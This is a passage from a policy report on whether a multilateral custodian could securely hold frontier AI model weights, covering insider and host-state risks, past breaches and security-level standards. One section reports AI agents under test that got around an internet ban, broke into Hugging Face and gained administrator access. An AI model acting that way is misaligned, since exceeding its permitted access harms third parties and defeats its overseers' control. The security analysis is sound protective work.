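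The case also suggests that the threat of punishment would do little to deter theft by a custodian's staff. American prosecutors had an American employer, witnesses and an 11-day trial, and still could not prove the link to a foreign government. If an employee fled home, the custodian would depend on his government to hand him over, and might be accusing that same government of having sent him.

### The host state as an insider

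The host country will know more about the custodian's site than any other member. Its planners will see the drawings, its builders may do the construction, and its citizens will probably work as guards. When the United States built a new embassy in Moscow around 1980, Soviet workers hid so many listening devices in it that the Americans eventually replaced the top floors using their own workers and materials. A custodian can hire builders from several countries and inspect parts before installation, but that makes construction slower and more expensive.

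Once the site is running, the host has some practical power over it through the guards. Thiergart and colleagues follow American rules for secret facilities, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the material is in locked containers and within five if it is not. A custodian has no army, so the guards will either come from the host or need its permission to carry weapons. The host could arrange for them to arrive late, or send them in during a false alarm.

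The host country could also put pressure on staff. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Britain can secretly order telecommunications companies to help its agencies reach data. A technician who lives in the host country with his family would find it hard to refuse such a request, whatever his nationality.

Electricity, cooling water and data lines are other possible weak points. Cutting the power to a sealed vault achieves little, since the drives do not need it. Under live custody, a power cut stops the service for every beneficiary once the generators run out of fuel, and new fuel has to travel on the host's roads. The host could also measure the site's power use for clues about what the chips are doing. Thiergart and colleagues require equipment that smooths the power supply to prevent this, but have not settled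 how to separate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

A headquarters agreement can make the site legally inviolable, as such agreements do for UN offices, so that police may not enter without the custodian's consent. This makes a raid more politically damaging but does not prevent secret entry. Members can better protect a sealed deposit by using threshold key sharing to keep the drives in one country and most of the key shares in others, so that the country hosting the drives cannot read the file.

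This separation is impossible while a model is running, because the readable weights and the machines that use them are in the same building. The choice of host therefore matters much more for live custody. A small neutral country would have less counterintelligence to offer than a larger state and might not be able to resist pressure from one. A depositor would be the least suitable host for the beneficiaries, since it could stop the service whenever it wanted. But it already has the weights, so hosting would not give it a model to steal unless the site also held other developers' models.

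### Mixed pairs, divided roles and a small staff

The two-person rule depends on the second person objecting to a theft. That is less likely if both people answer to the same intelligence service, so the custodian should pair employees from states that do not trust each other.

Suppose a hostile service has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting any one employee, and that 12 employees work in six fixed pairs. If recruiting one partner makes it no easier to recruit the other, the service has about a 0.24 per cent chance of recruiting both members of at least one pair. If the partners are from the same country, and recruiting one gives the service a 50 per cent chance of recruiting the other, the overall chance rises to about 6 per cent. Pairing employees from different countries keeps the risk closer to the lower figure, but pairing an American with a Canadian would not help much because their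 governments share intelligence closely.

Nationality is a rough guide at best, as Shevchenko's case shows, because a foreign service can bribe or blackmail someone whose own government is loyal to the escrow. The NIST guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion less likely. Rotation gives a spy less time to win over an honest partner, but any two spies will eventually share a shift. In the example, the chance that the 12 employees include at least two recruits is about 2.3 per cent, nearly ten times the risk with fixed pairs. Two spies for different services would not normally know about each other, so I would not read that figure as the chance of a theft.

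The custodian should also give no single role access to both the weights and the keys. This is simple for a sealed deposit. The people who look after the drives never hold key shares, and the key holders work elsewhere and enter the vault only for a ceremony. A thief would then need accomplices in both groups.

Live custody blurs the division, since anyone who controls the running machines can potentially reach readable weights without a key. The employees who approve software for the enclave are the most dangerous there, because they could approve a program with a hidden function that exports the weights. They should not also run the machines or maintain the hardware that limits outgoing data. Ideally, the three jobs would go to people from different blocs.

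Keeping the staff small helps more than any of this. If an intelligence service has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting each employee, it has about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one out of 60, but only about 22 per cent out of 12. A sealed vault can stay locked with nobody inside between checks, so a dozen people with level 5 access might be enough. Live custody needs more people, because keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week. Keeping two people in one control room therefore takes about ten, not counting the staff who repair chips and cooling pumps.

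Keeping the staff small partly conflicts with the members' wish for posts, but a government that mainly wants prestige or reassurance doesn't need a permanent employee with level 5 access. It can get prestige from a post in the legal or finance department, away from the vault, and reassurance by sending an observer to the ceremonies and checking the file's hash against its own record.

### Whether mutual suspicion helps

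Some of the features that make a multilateral staff hard to vet could also make its spies easier to catch. People in a company tend to trust each other, and Ding's colleague may have thought scanning a badge was a harmless favour. An employee from a rival state would be less likely to do that favour and more likely to report the request. Member states would also have a reason to watch one another's citizens, so the custodian would have several counterintelligence services where a company has at most one. A manager could not easily suppress a warning like Veerman's if it went to every member at once.

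This argument is persuasive for anything done in front of witnesses, such as a ceremony or a visit to the vault. It is weaker for what happens outside work, where recruitment usually takes place. A government that learns of a spy from a secret source may keep quiet to protect the source, or let the spy continue in order to see where he leads. If Lubbers was right, that happened with Khan. Members may also accuse innocent people to get a rival's citizens removed, and after a few false alarms the staff will stop taking accusations seriously.

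Mutual suspicion therefore probably does more to stop one member from openly taking control than to keep individual spies out. This weakness matters less for a sealed deposit, where a single spy can do little, than for live custody, where one well-placed engineer might be able to steal the weights.

The custodian would need a way to act on suspicion before it had proof. At the request of any two members, it could suspend an employee's access while it investigated, and keep the employee on full pay. But a depositor that wanted to block a release could use the same rule against the key holders. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, the depositor and one ally could accuse three key holders on the day the beneficiaries asked for the key, leaving only two able to act. To prevent this, each key holder should have a deputy from the same state, already vetted, who takes over the share as soon as the holder is suspended.

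## How comparable repositories have fared

Nobody has yet run an escrow of frontier weights, so the nearest evidence comes from organisations that kept other valuable secrets in one place. Spies and criminals have stolen from several of them. Most of the known thefts involved secrets on networked machines in daily use rather than secrets kept offline.

### Central stores of secrets

In March 2011, hackers broke into RSA, an American company that sold a login device called SecurID to banks, governments and arms makers. The device shows a number that changes about once a minute, which it calculates from a built-in secret called a seed. Anyone with the seed can produce the same numbers. RSA kept its customers' seeds in a central store, apparently to help customers who lost their own copies.

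The hackers, whom American officials later linked to China, emailed a spreadsheet to a few employees. One of them opened it, which let the hackers into the network through a previously unknown software flaw. RSA's staff detected the attack within about two weeks, while it was still under way, but too late to stop the theft of the seeds. In May, somebody used the stolen information to attack Lockheed Martin, which builds fighter jets. Lockheed noticed quickly and said it had lost no customer or employee data. About 40 million of RSA's devices were in use, and the company offered many customers replacements. Replacing the devices could make the stolen seeds useless, but a custodian of model weights cannot cancel them once they are stolen.

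Hackers, whom American officials believed to be Chinese, stole irreplaceable data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. They took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and security clearance background files covering 21.5 million people. The files included details of applicants' relatives, debts and foreign contacts.

Hackers got into the network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with a contractor's login in May 2014. OPM was already watching another intruder, which it expelled at the end of that month. It thought it had solved the problem, but the second group stayed for about 11 months, until April 2015. Encrypting the files would probably not have helped, because the hackers had a valid login.

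A weight custodian would have a smaller version of the archive that hackers stole from OPM. The SL5 draft standard bases its staff disclosure form on the one in that archive. A foreign service that stole the custodian's personnel files would learn which employees were in debt or had relatives it could threaten. The custodian should therefore keep those files offline too, and store the key holders' files in a separate place.

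In the third case, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and considers Chinese obtained a single key that Microsoft used to sign logins to its services. Microsoft's systems accept any login that carries a valid signature. The key was made in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw it also worked on the accounts of companies and governments. In May and June 2023, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

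The State Department noticed the intrusion after about a month and told Microsoft. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft should have retired the key years before, but it changed these keys by hand and had stopped doing so in 2021 after one change caused a major outage.

An escrow custodian would face the same temptation to put off security work that might interrupt the service, since its purpose is to keep a model available. A theft would also be harder to notice. Storm-0558 had to use its key on Microsoft's own systems, where a careful customer could see odd logins, but a thief with stolen weights can run the model in private.

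### International bodies

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The boot held equipment for breaking into the building's wireless network. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. With British help, Dutch military intelligence caught the officers on 13 April, three days after they landed in the Netherlands, and expelled them before they got into the network.

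In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discovered that intruders had accessed records on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing, detained or separated from their families. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the records, and a Swiss company hosted the servers. The intruders had entered 70 days earlier through a known software flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched, using some code written specifically for its servers. The ICRC has not publicly named a culprit.

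The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, detected an intrusion in September 2023, six months after it issued an arrest warrant for President Putin. It later described the attack as espionage. In late June 2025, it detected another attack, which it called sophisticated and targeted. The court has not said who was responsible, how they got in, how long they stayed or what they took.

These bodies run ordinary offices with email, visitors and wireless networks, so their security problems are better evidence of the risks to a custodian's headquarters than to its vault. Thieves would still have reason to target the headquarters, because its files would show when the next deposit ceremony was due and who would carry the key shares.

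Of the three, only the OPCW escaped without a loss, largely because of its host's intelligence service. Dutch intelligence also stopped a Russian officer who tried to join the criminal court as an intern in 2022 under a false Brazilian identity. A capable host is therefore very valuable to an international body, though a custodian of the weights would also have to guard against that host.

### What has happened to model weights

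People who had permission to hold the weights caused the two best-known leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies had already spread. Nobody has publicly identified who did it.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where it came from.

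A custodian that released weights to a dozen states could expect similar leaks. Marking each state's copy differently might make officials more careful, but it could not undo a leak. But LLaMA leaked while Meta was sharing it fairly widely and for free, so a recipient had little to lose. A government that had paid to join the escrow and might need it again would probably guard its copy better.

Hugging Face, an American company, is the closest thing to a central repository of models. It runs the main public library of open-weight models and stores private models and data for customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were stuck on questions that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. Greenblatt's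 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200, more than the 1,000 people in RAND's top category of attacker, although these agents could only hack and nobody was directing them.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets when they processed it, and soon used a related trick to run their own commands. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

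Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, using AI to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI adds that its agents downloaded four private code repositories. Neither company reports losing model weights, which the agents were not looking for.

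OpenAI was slower to notice what its own agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting around the internet ban. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. As at RSA and OPM, there were early warnings, but people either misjudged them or did not pass them to those who could have acted.

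The agents in this incident got in through a data file, which Hugging Face had to process because its business is handling other people's files. An escrow custodian would also have to process depositors' files, and should open them only on a machine whose compromise would do little harm.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried to analyse it with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A custodian should have such a model installed and tested before it needs one, particularly if the developers of the commercial models are also its depositors.

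OpenAI's response resembled a sealed deposit. It moved the weights of the unreleased research model responsible for most of the break-in, and those of closely related versions, into restricted storage. It also deleted the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. A developer can do this only with models it is willing to stop using.

### Whether anyone has stolen closed frontier weights

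Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public in the year since.

The theft of NovelAI's image model in October 2022 is an older exception, if smaller models count. Intruders broke into the code repositories of the company behind NovelAI, a paid service for writing stories and making pictures, and the model was soon circulating online. It was a modified version of an open model, so it was far from the frontier. But the company meant to keep it private, which makes this a better example of theft than LLaMA or Mistral.

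Several incidents in 2026 came closer to frontier models, but none reportedly involved stolen weights. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly managed to use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They could use the model but did not have a copy of it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes American agencies' allegations in September that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models had been targeted for distillation, which does not require the weights either.

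In October, criminals twice stole data from Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. The second time, they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing records, credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses, but does not mention weights. The same month, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported on a device that OpenAI had found at its San Francisco offices around 30 September.

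Criminals seem to prefer stealing access to AI models over stealing the models themselves. Greig describes a growing trade in hijacked accounts, which thieves use to run up AI bills at the owner's expense. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Hijacking an account spares criminals from having to move terabytes of data or find chips to run a model. Live custody would give them accounts to hijack in every beneficiary state, whereas a sealed deposit has no user accounts.

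### The cryptographers' case against key escrow

The best-known argument against central stores of secrets comes from a dispute over encryption. In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could have combined the halves to listen in. The plan failed, but officials kept asking for similar systems.

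*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, published in 1997 by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and nine other security experts, set out what was wrong with all key escrow plans. Ordinary encryption can ensure that only the people communicating ever have the key, and they can destroy it afterwards. Escrow adds a second way to read the message, which the users do not control. Whoever holds the keys for many users also becomes an attractive target, because one successful theft or one bribed employee can expose them all.

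The government's requirements increased the risk. Officials wanted access within two hours of a request, day or night, without the user knowing. A key centre would have had to keep its keys readily accessible and judge quickly whether each request was genuine, so forging a request might have worked as well as breaking in. The system would also have had to serve thousands of agencies and many millions of users, and nobody had built anything that complex and made it secure.

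*Keys Under Doormats*, written by the same eleven authors and four others, repeated the argument in 2015, when officials wanted access to encrypted phones and messages. It cited the newly discovered theft at OPM as an example of what happens when many people depend on one institution's security. Greece provided another example. Intruders there used the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The argument became stronger in 2024, when American officials confirmed that Chinese hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance from telephone companies.

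The argument applies to weight escrow only in part.

| | Government key escrow | Sealed deposit | Live custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to give access | Two hours, day or night | Days or weeks | Seconds, once the service is open |
| Secrets in store | Many millions of keys | A few models | A few models |
| Who could read the secret without escrow | Only the users | The developer | The developer |
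| Useful life of a stolen secret | Often years | Months | Months |

The time allowed to meet a request is probably the most important difference. If the beneficiaries can wait a week, the key shares can stay in safes in different countries, and their holders can check a request with one another before anyone travels. There might be only one request in several years, so it could get more attention than a key centre could give each of thousands. A forger would have to deceive representatives of three governments, in person, about an event as public as an international cut-off.

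Weight escrow also compares favourably with key escrow because a thief can already try to steal the weights from the developer, so escrow only adds a second target. Without key escrow, only the users would have the key, so introducing it creates a weakness in a system that might otherwise have none.

The danger of concentration does carry over, and it grows with every model and every member. The experts' warning about complexity also applies. An escrow with a dozen governments, several depositors and disputed release conditions would still be complex, though less so than a national system for phone calls. The beneficiaries would also have a reason to keep asking for faster release, especially after an 18-day cut-off like the one in June 2026. If the release time fell to a few hours, the custodian would have to keep the key shares close together and ready for use, and would then have most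 of the weaknesses that Abelson and Anderson described.

Live custody has these weaknesses from the start because users expect answers over a network at any hour, so the cryptographers' argument applies almost in full to this form of escrow.

### Secrets that have stayed secret

The internet's naming system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The root key, at the top of this system, lets computers check that nobody has forged the translations. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), an American non-profit, has kept this key since 2010 without any known theft.

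ICANN stores the key in tamper-resistant devices in two guarded buildings, one in California and one in Virginia. The devices are never connected to a network. About four times a year, staff and volunteers from several countries meet, take a device out of its safe and use it to sign the data for the coming months. Each site has seven volunteers, at least three of whom must take part. ICANN publishes the script in advance and broadcasts the ceremony online, so the key's security cannot depend on keeping the procedure secret.

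The system has also coped with mishaps. In February 2020, a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled through the lock. That spring, the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Some sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, who then signed enough data for nine months instead of three. This kept the internet running, but for one ceremony the staff held access that the rules normally divided between them and the volunteers. The holders of an escrow key would face similar pressure if a crisis kept some of them from travelling, and they should agree in advance which exceptions they would allow.

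An intruder misused similar keys at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. The company kept its signing keys in secure hardware, but computers on its network could use them. In the summer of 2011, the intruder reached those computers and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion after about a month but did not disclose it, and the public learned of it only in late August, when a user in Iran reported a browser warning. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

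ICANN's record is good evidence that many parties can run an offline vault for years, and a sealed deposit would use much the same methods. It is weaker evidence that such a vault would survive a billion-dollar attack, because the root key is probably less tempting to steal than a frontier model. A thief would have to intercept people's internet traffic to use the key, and forgeries made with it might be noticed. ICANN could then replace the key, as it did in a routine change in 2018. The root key also never has to leave its device, even when in use, whereas the key to a sealed deposit eventually unlocks the weights.

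### What the public record leaves out

These cases are a biased sample, because a theft enters the record only if the victim notices it and someone makes it public. Storm-0558 was discovered because it used its key, and RSA detected its attackers during the theft. If a spy copied a file unnoticed, the theft would not appear in any list of breaches, and the owner would still consider the secret safe. Even the root key's clean record means only that nobody has seen a sign of theft.

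Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later.

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. LawAI, a research institute, concluded that three of the law's four categories did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and that the fourth might not either. Some developers have also signed a European code under which, Bengio and colleagues note, they report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither the law nor the code guarantees that the public would hear of a theft.

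The absence of confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence of how safe frontier weights are. Suppose five developers have each guarded valuable weights for three years, for a total of 15 developer-years without a confirmed theft. If every theft became public, an annual risk of 18 per cent per developer would still leave about a one in 20 chance of no confirmed thefts. If only one theft in four became public, an annual risk of 72 per cent would leave the same chance. The true risk is probably well below 72 per cent, but the public record is not enough to rule out a risk that high.

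The sample is also biased against central stores, because years without a break-in go unreported and critics of escrow collect failures. There is no list of all the organisations that hold concentrated secrets, so nobody can calculate what share of them have been robbed. The cases are more useful for comparing ways of keeping a secret, but they may make the advantage of offline storage look larger than it is, because the theft of a key in use is easier to notice than the theft of one in a safe.

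## Whether a custodian could reach the required level

A custodian that pools current frontier models needs SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even the best current practice at AI developers falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A custodian would therefore be attempting what much richer organisations have not yet managed. Its job would be easier in one respect, because it would only have to keep or run finished models, not develop new ones.

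### Where developers stand

Anthropic's public commitments fall well short of SL5. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023, revised many times since) sets out rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic calls the current protections for its most powerful models ASL-3, a term unrelated to RAND's SL3. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so Anthropic's commitment seems to fall between SL2 and SL3, though its actual defences may be better than it has promised.

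Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to maintain or improve ASL-3. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can greatly speed up AI research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused to improve its defences, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Even the industry-wide recommendation is one level below what a pool of frontier models needs.

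OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more modest and is meant to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law. Its security controls follow general commercial standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These standards work well for ordinary data centres, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that they do not fit sites that train frontier models. For example, they give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Developers therefore have to either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

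Outside estimates from 2025 were pessimistic. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study which found that neither AI companies nor existing data centres could protect weights from theft by states. Thiergart said in her talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared the companies' public plans and found that Google DeepMind intended to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

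Defences have probably improved since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of July 2027 for completing most of a long list of improvements against theft and tampering. In October, the company added goals for the physical security of its data centres. A fair guess is that the leading developers are now near SL3, with some defences above that level and some below. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on current plans, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Anthropic considers this plausible as soon as early 2027.

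### The path to SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Developers would complete the slow preparations in advance so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. They would not have to operate at that level all the time.

Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on those preparations in their draft standard. Shielded buildings take years to plan and construct, and an organisation needs time to learn how to vet and monitor its staff. Suitable chips may take longest, because manufacturers need years to develop new security features and a buyer has to press for them while the chip is still being designed.

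The draft describes one method that would work without the manufacturers' help. A kernel is a small program that controls what an AI chip calculates, and engineers can fuse several kernels into one fixed program. If the chips ran only fused kernels, staff could check that no kernel, or combination of kernels, sends out weights. This restriction makes the software harder to build. The method might suit a custodian better than a research company, because a custodian running a few finished models would need far fewer kernels.

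A custodian needs SL5 on the day the first frontier model arrives, so the six-month switch would be of little use. A stolen frontier model keeps its value for about six months, and a custodian that accepted the weights first and strengthened its defences afterwards would be exposed for most of that time.

Custodians do not yet have a finished standard to build to. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 and leaves many controls for later revisions. It also lets an organisation's own security chief approve its buildings, which is unlikely to satisfy a dozen governments. The draft relies heavily on US government specifications, including one from the NSA for shielded cabinets, so a custodian that followed it would be using defences that the US government, a potential attacker, knows very well.

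Other standards are being developed. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a companion set of building rules called AI705. An SL3 standard could help a custodian secure older models that open-weight models have overtaken.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers less than a custodian needs. It deals only with the computing environment and leaves the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. Those account for most of the security problem for a sealed vault. The draft is more relevant to live custody. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that the draft divides responsibility among the site's operator, its users and the model's owner, but puts most of the emphasis on the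 operator. The draft is voluntary, though Wiley expects government contracts may eventually require it.

### What SL5 would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, beginning with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories.

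A custodian would need something closer to one of the pilots. Nevo suggests that the pilots could also shelter a model in an emergency, if its importance became clear only after training. If a full programme cost $24 billion and 12 members shared it equally, each would pay $2 billion. A site costing one-twentieth as much would cost each member $100 million, which is within the range Woodward and Rogoyski give for a national store of open weights with the chips to run them. The saving might be smaller in practice, because a small site needs many of the same guards, shielding and background checks as a large one.

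RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most encouraging evidence for live custody. It proposes an SL5 site that only runs finished models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. The design divides the computers into groups connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical parts behave as intended.

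The site would have few outside connections, software that rarely changes and very restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends this setup for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. Even with data diodes, the site would still need to limit outgoing data.

Comer and Young (2026) explain in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* how a RAND project arrived at similar choices. The team listed the losses the site had to prevent, then removed every feature the site could do without. It chose a site that works intermittently, tolerates delays, has no networking and keeps very few people on the premises. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited improvement.

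Anthropic's experience at first seems to contradict RAND. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company also postponed part of its work on an isolated prototype from May to September to free people for more urgent improvements. By October it had built the prototype and used it to measure how much productivity its staff would lose, but had done little on physical security.

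Most of these doubts concern research, which requires many people to change code and run experiments. Anthropic plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Its plans and RAND's design both suggest that running a model in isolation is much easier than developing one there. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so a custodian could not order a proven site.

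### How a custodian compares with a developer

A custodian's work is simpler than a developer's, but it would start with fewer people, less money and less help.

| | Developer | Sealed deposit | Live custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need regular access | Many researchers and engineers | A few staff and key holders | Operators and repair staff |
| Software changes | Constant | None between deposits | With new models and urgent repairs |
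| Network | Links to staff and customers | None | Isolated offices or a gateway |
| Security team at the start | Established | None | None |
| Counter-intelligence | Help from its own government | Whatever members share | Whatever members share |
| Influence over chip makers | Considerable | Unnecessary | Slight |
| Money | Sales and investors | Members' contributions | Members' contributions, perhaps fees |

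The custodian's greatest advantage is that it can improve security with little loss of useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run while it strengthened its safeguards. A custodian does not train models or have competitors, so it would not have to weigh security against such a delay.

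A custodian also has less to protect than a developer, because it holds mainly weights, which RAND considers much easier to contain than a developer's know-how. It can also build a new site with the right defences from the start, which is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. But data centres outside the West will be especially vulnerable, according to the same paper, so a neutral location may create its own security problems.

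Recruiting a competent security team would be slow because few people understand both AI systems and state espionage, and they can earn more at AI companies. Developers could lend staff or advice, and OpenAI has promised to give recommended security controls to outside testers who do riskier work with its Astra model. But relying on depositors' experts would reveal the custodian's defences to organisations that might later want to block a release.

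The Task Force's timetable gives a rough idea of how long this might take. The Task Force began work in March 2025 and aims for 2028 or 2029, which gives companies that already have security teams about three to nearly five years. A custodian that started in early 2027 and took as long would be ready between 2030 and the end of 2031. It could save time by copying finished designs and skipping everything to do with training, but negotiating a treaty among its members could use up the time saved.

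Shared funding is another weakness. Members may pay late or use their contributions as leverage, as the United States has done by withholding dues from United Nations bodies. A depositor that paid the largest share could weaken the site just by stopping its payments. The members could guard against this by paying several years' costs into a fund before the custodian accepts any weights.

### What a state supplies that money cannot buy

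Even a well-funded custodian would lack powers that only governments have. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important security priority. Thiergart and colleagues suggest strengthening staff vetting through classified contracts or arrangements for sharing information with the government.

Nevo wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with secret software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers cannot fully match these methods. He also wants the government to share technology that protects hardware from tampering, including some it has previously kept to itself. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers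 as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

The main difficulty for a multilateral custodian is that it needs help from intelligence services to reach SL5, but its members want it to be independent of any one government. Each kind of help also gives the government that provides it an opportunity to steal the weights.

| Help the custodian needs | Why it needs a state | How that state could abuse its role |
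|---|---|---|
| Warning of planned thefts | Spies and intercepted messages | Keep quiet about its own or an ally's operation |
| Staff vetting | Police, tax and travel records | Clear its own agents |
| Realistic test attacks | Secret techniques | Keep a list of the weaknesses it finds |
| Arrests and armed guards | Legal authority | Use the same authority to enter the site |
| Retaliation against thieves | Sanctions or military force | Refuse to act against an ally |

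The American authors had American companies in mind, so they had no reason to ask whether several governments could share these tasks. They make a good case that a custodian needs help from states, but not that one state must provide all of it.

### The American review framework

In the nearest existing case of outside custody, the custodian is the depositor's own government, which avoids the difficulty. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the system gives the US government an exclusive preview before any "trusted partner". The NSA director determines which models qualify (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

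Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the model stays in a high-security environment during that time, with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes this to mean that even the developer's own staff would face restrictions. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the framework should include rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure.

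The companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement. This suggests that leading developers will accept outside custody before launch, at least when their own government asks. An escrow would also need to receive weights before launch to help in a cut-off like the one in June.

The framework contains much less information about whether the custody is secure. The public does not know who runs the high-security environments or what level of attacker those environments could stop. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the reviews, which probably increases the number of people with access. If five developers each submitted three models a year for the full 30 days, the reviewers would hold an average of 1.2 unreleased models, so their sites would be permanent targets, much like an escrow.

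An escrow could not copy the framework's secrecy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that American allies outside the process would have to guess how it works. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American developer might need the US government's permission to make a deposit before launch.

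### Getting help without depending on one government

A custodian could rely mainly on its host. It would need some help from the host anyway, since only the host can lawfully make arrests on its territory. But a host strong enough to stop OC5 attackers could probably steal the weights itself, so this works only if every other member is willing to trust the host with the weights.

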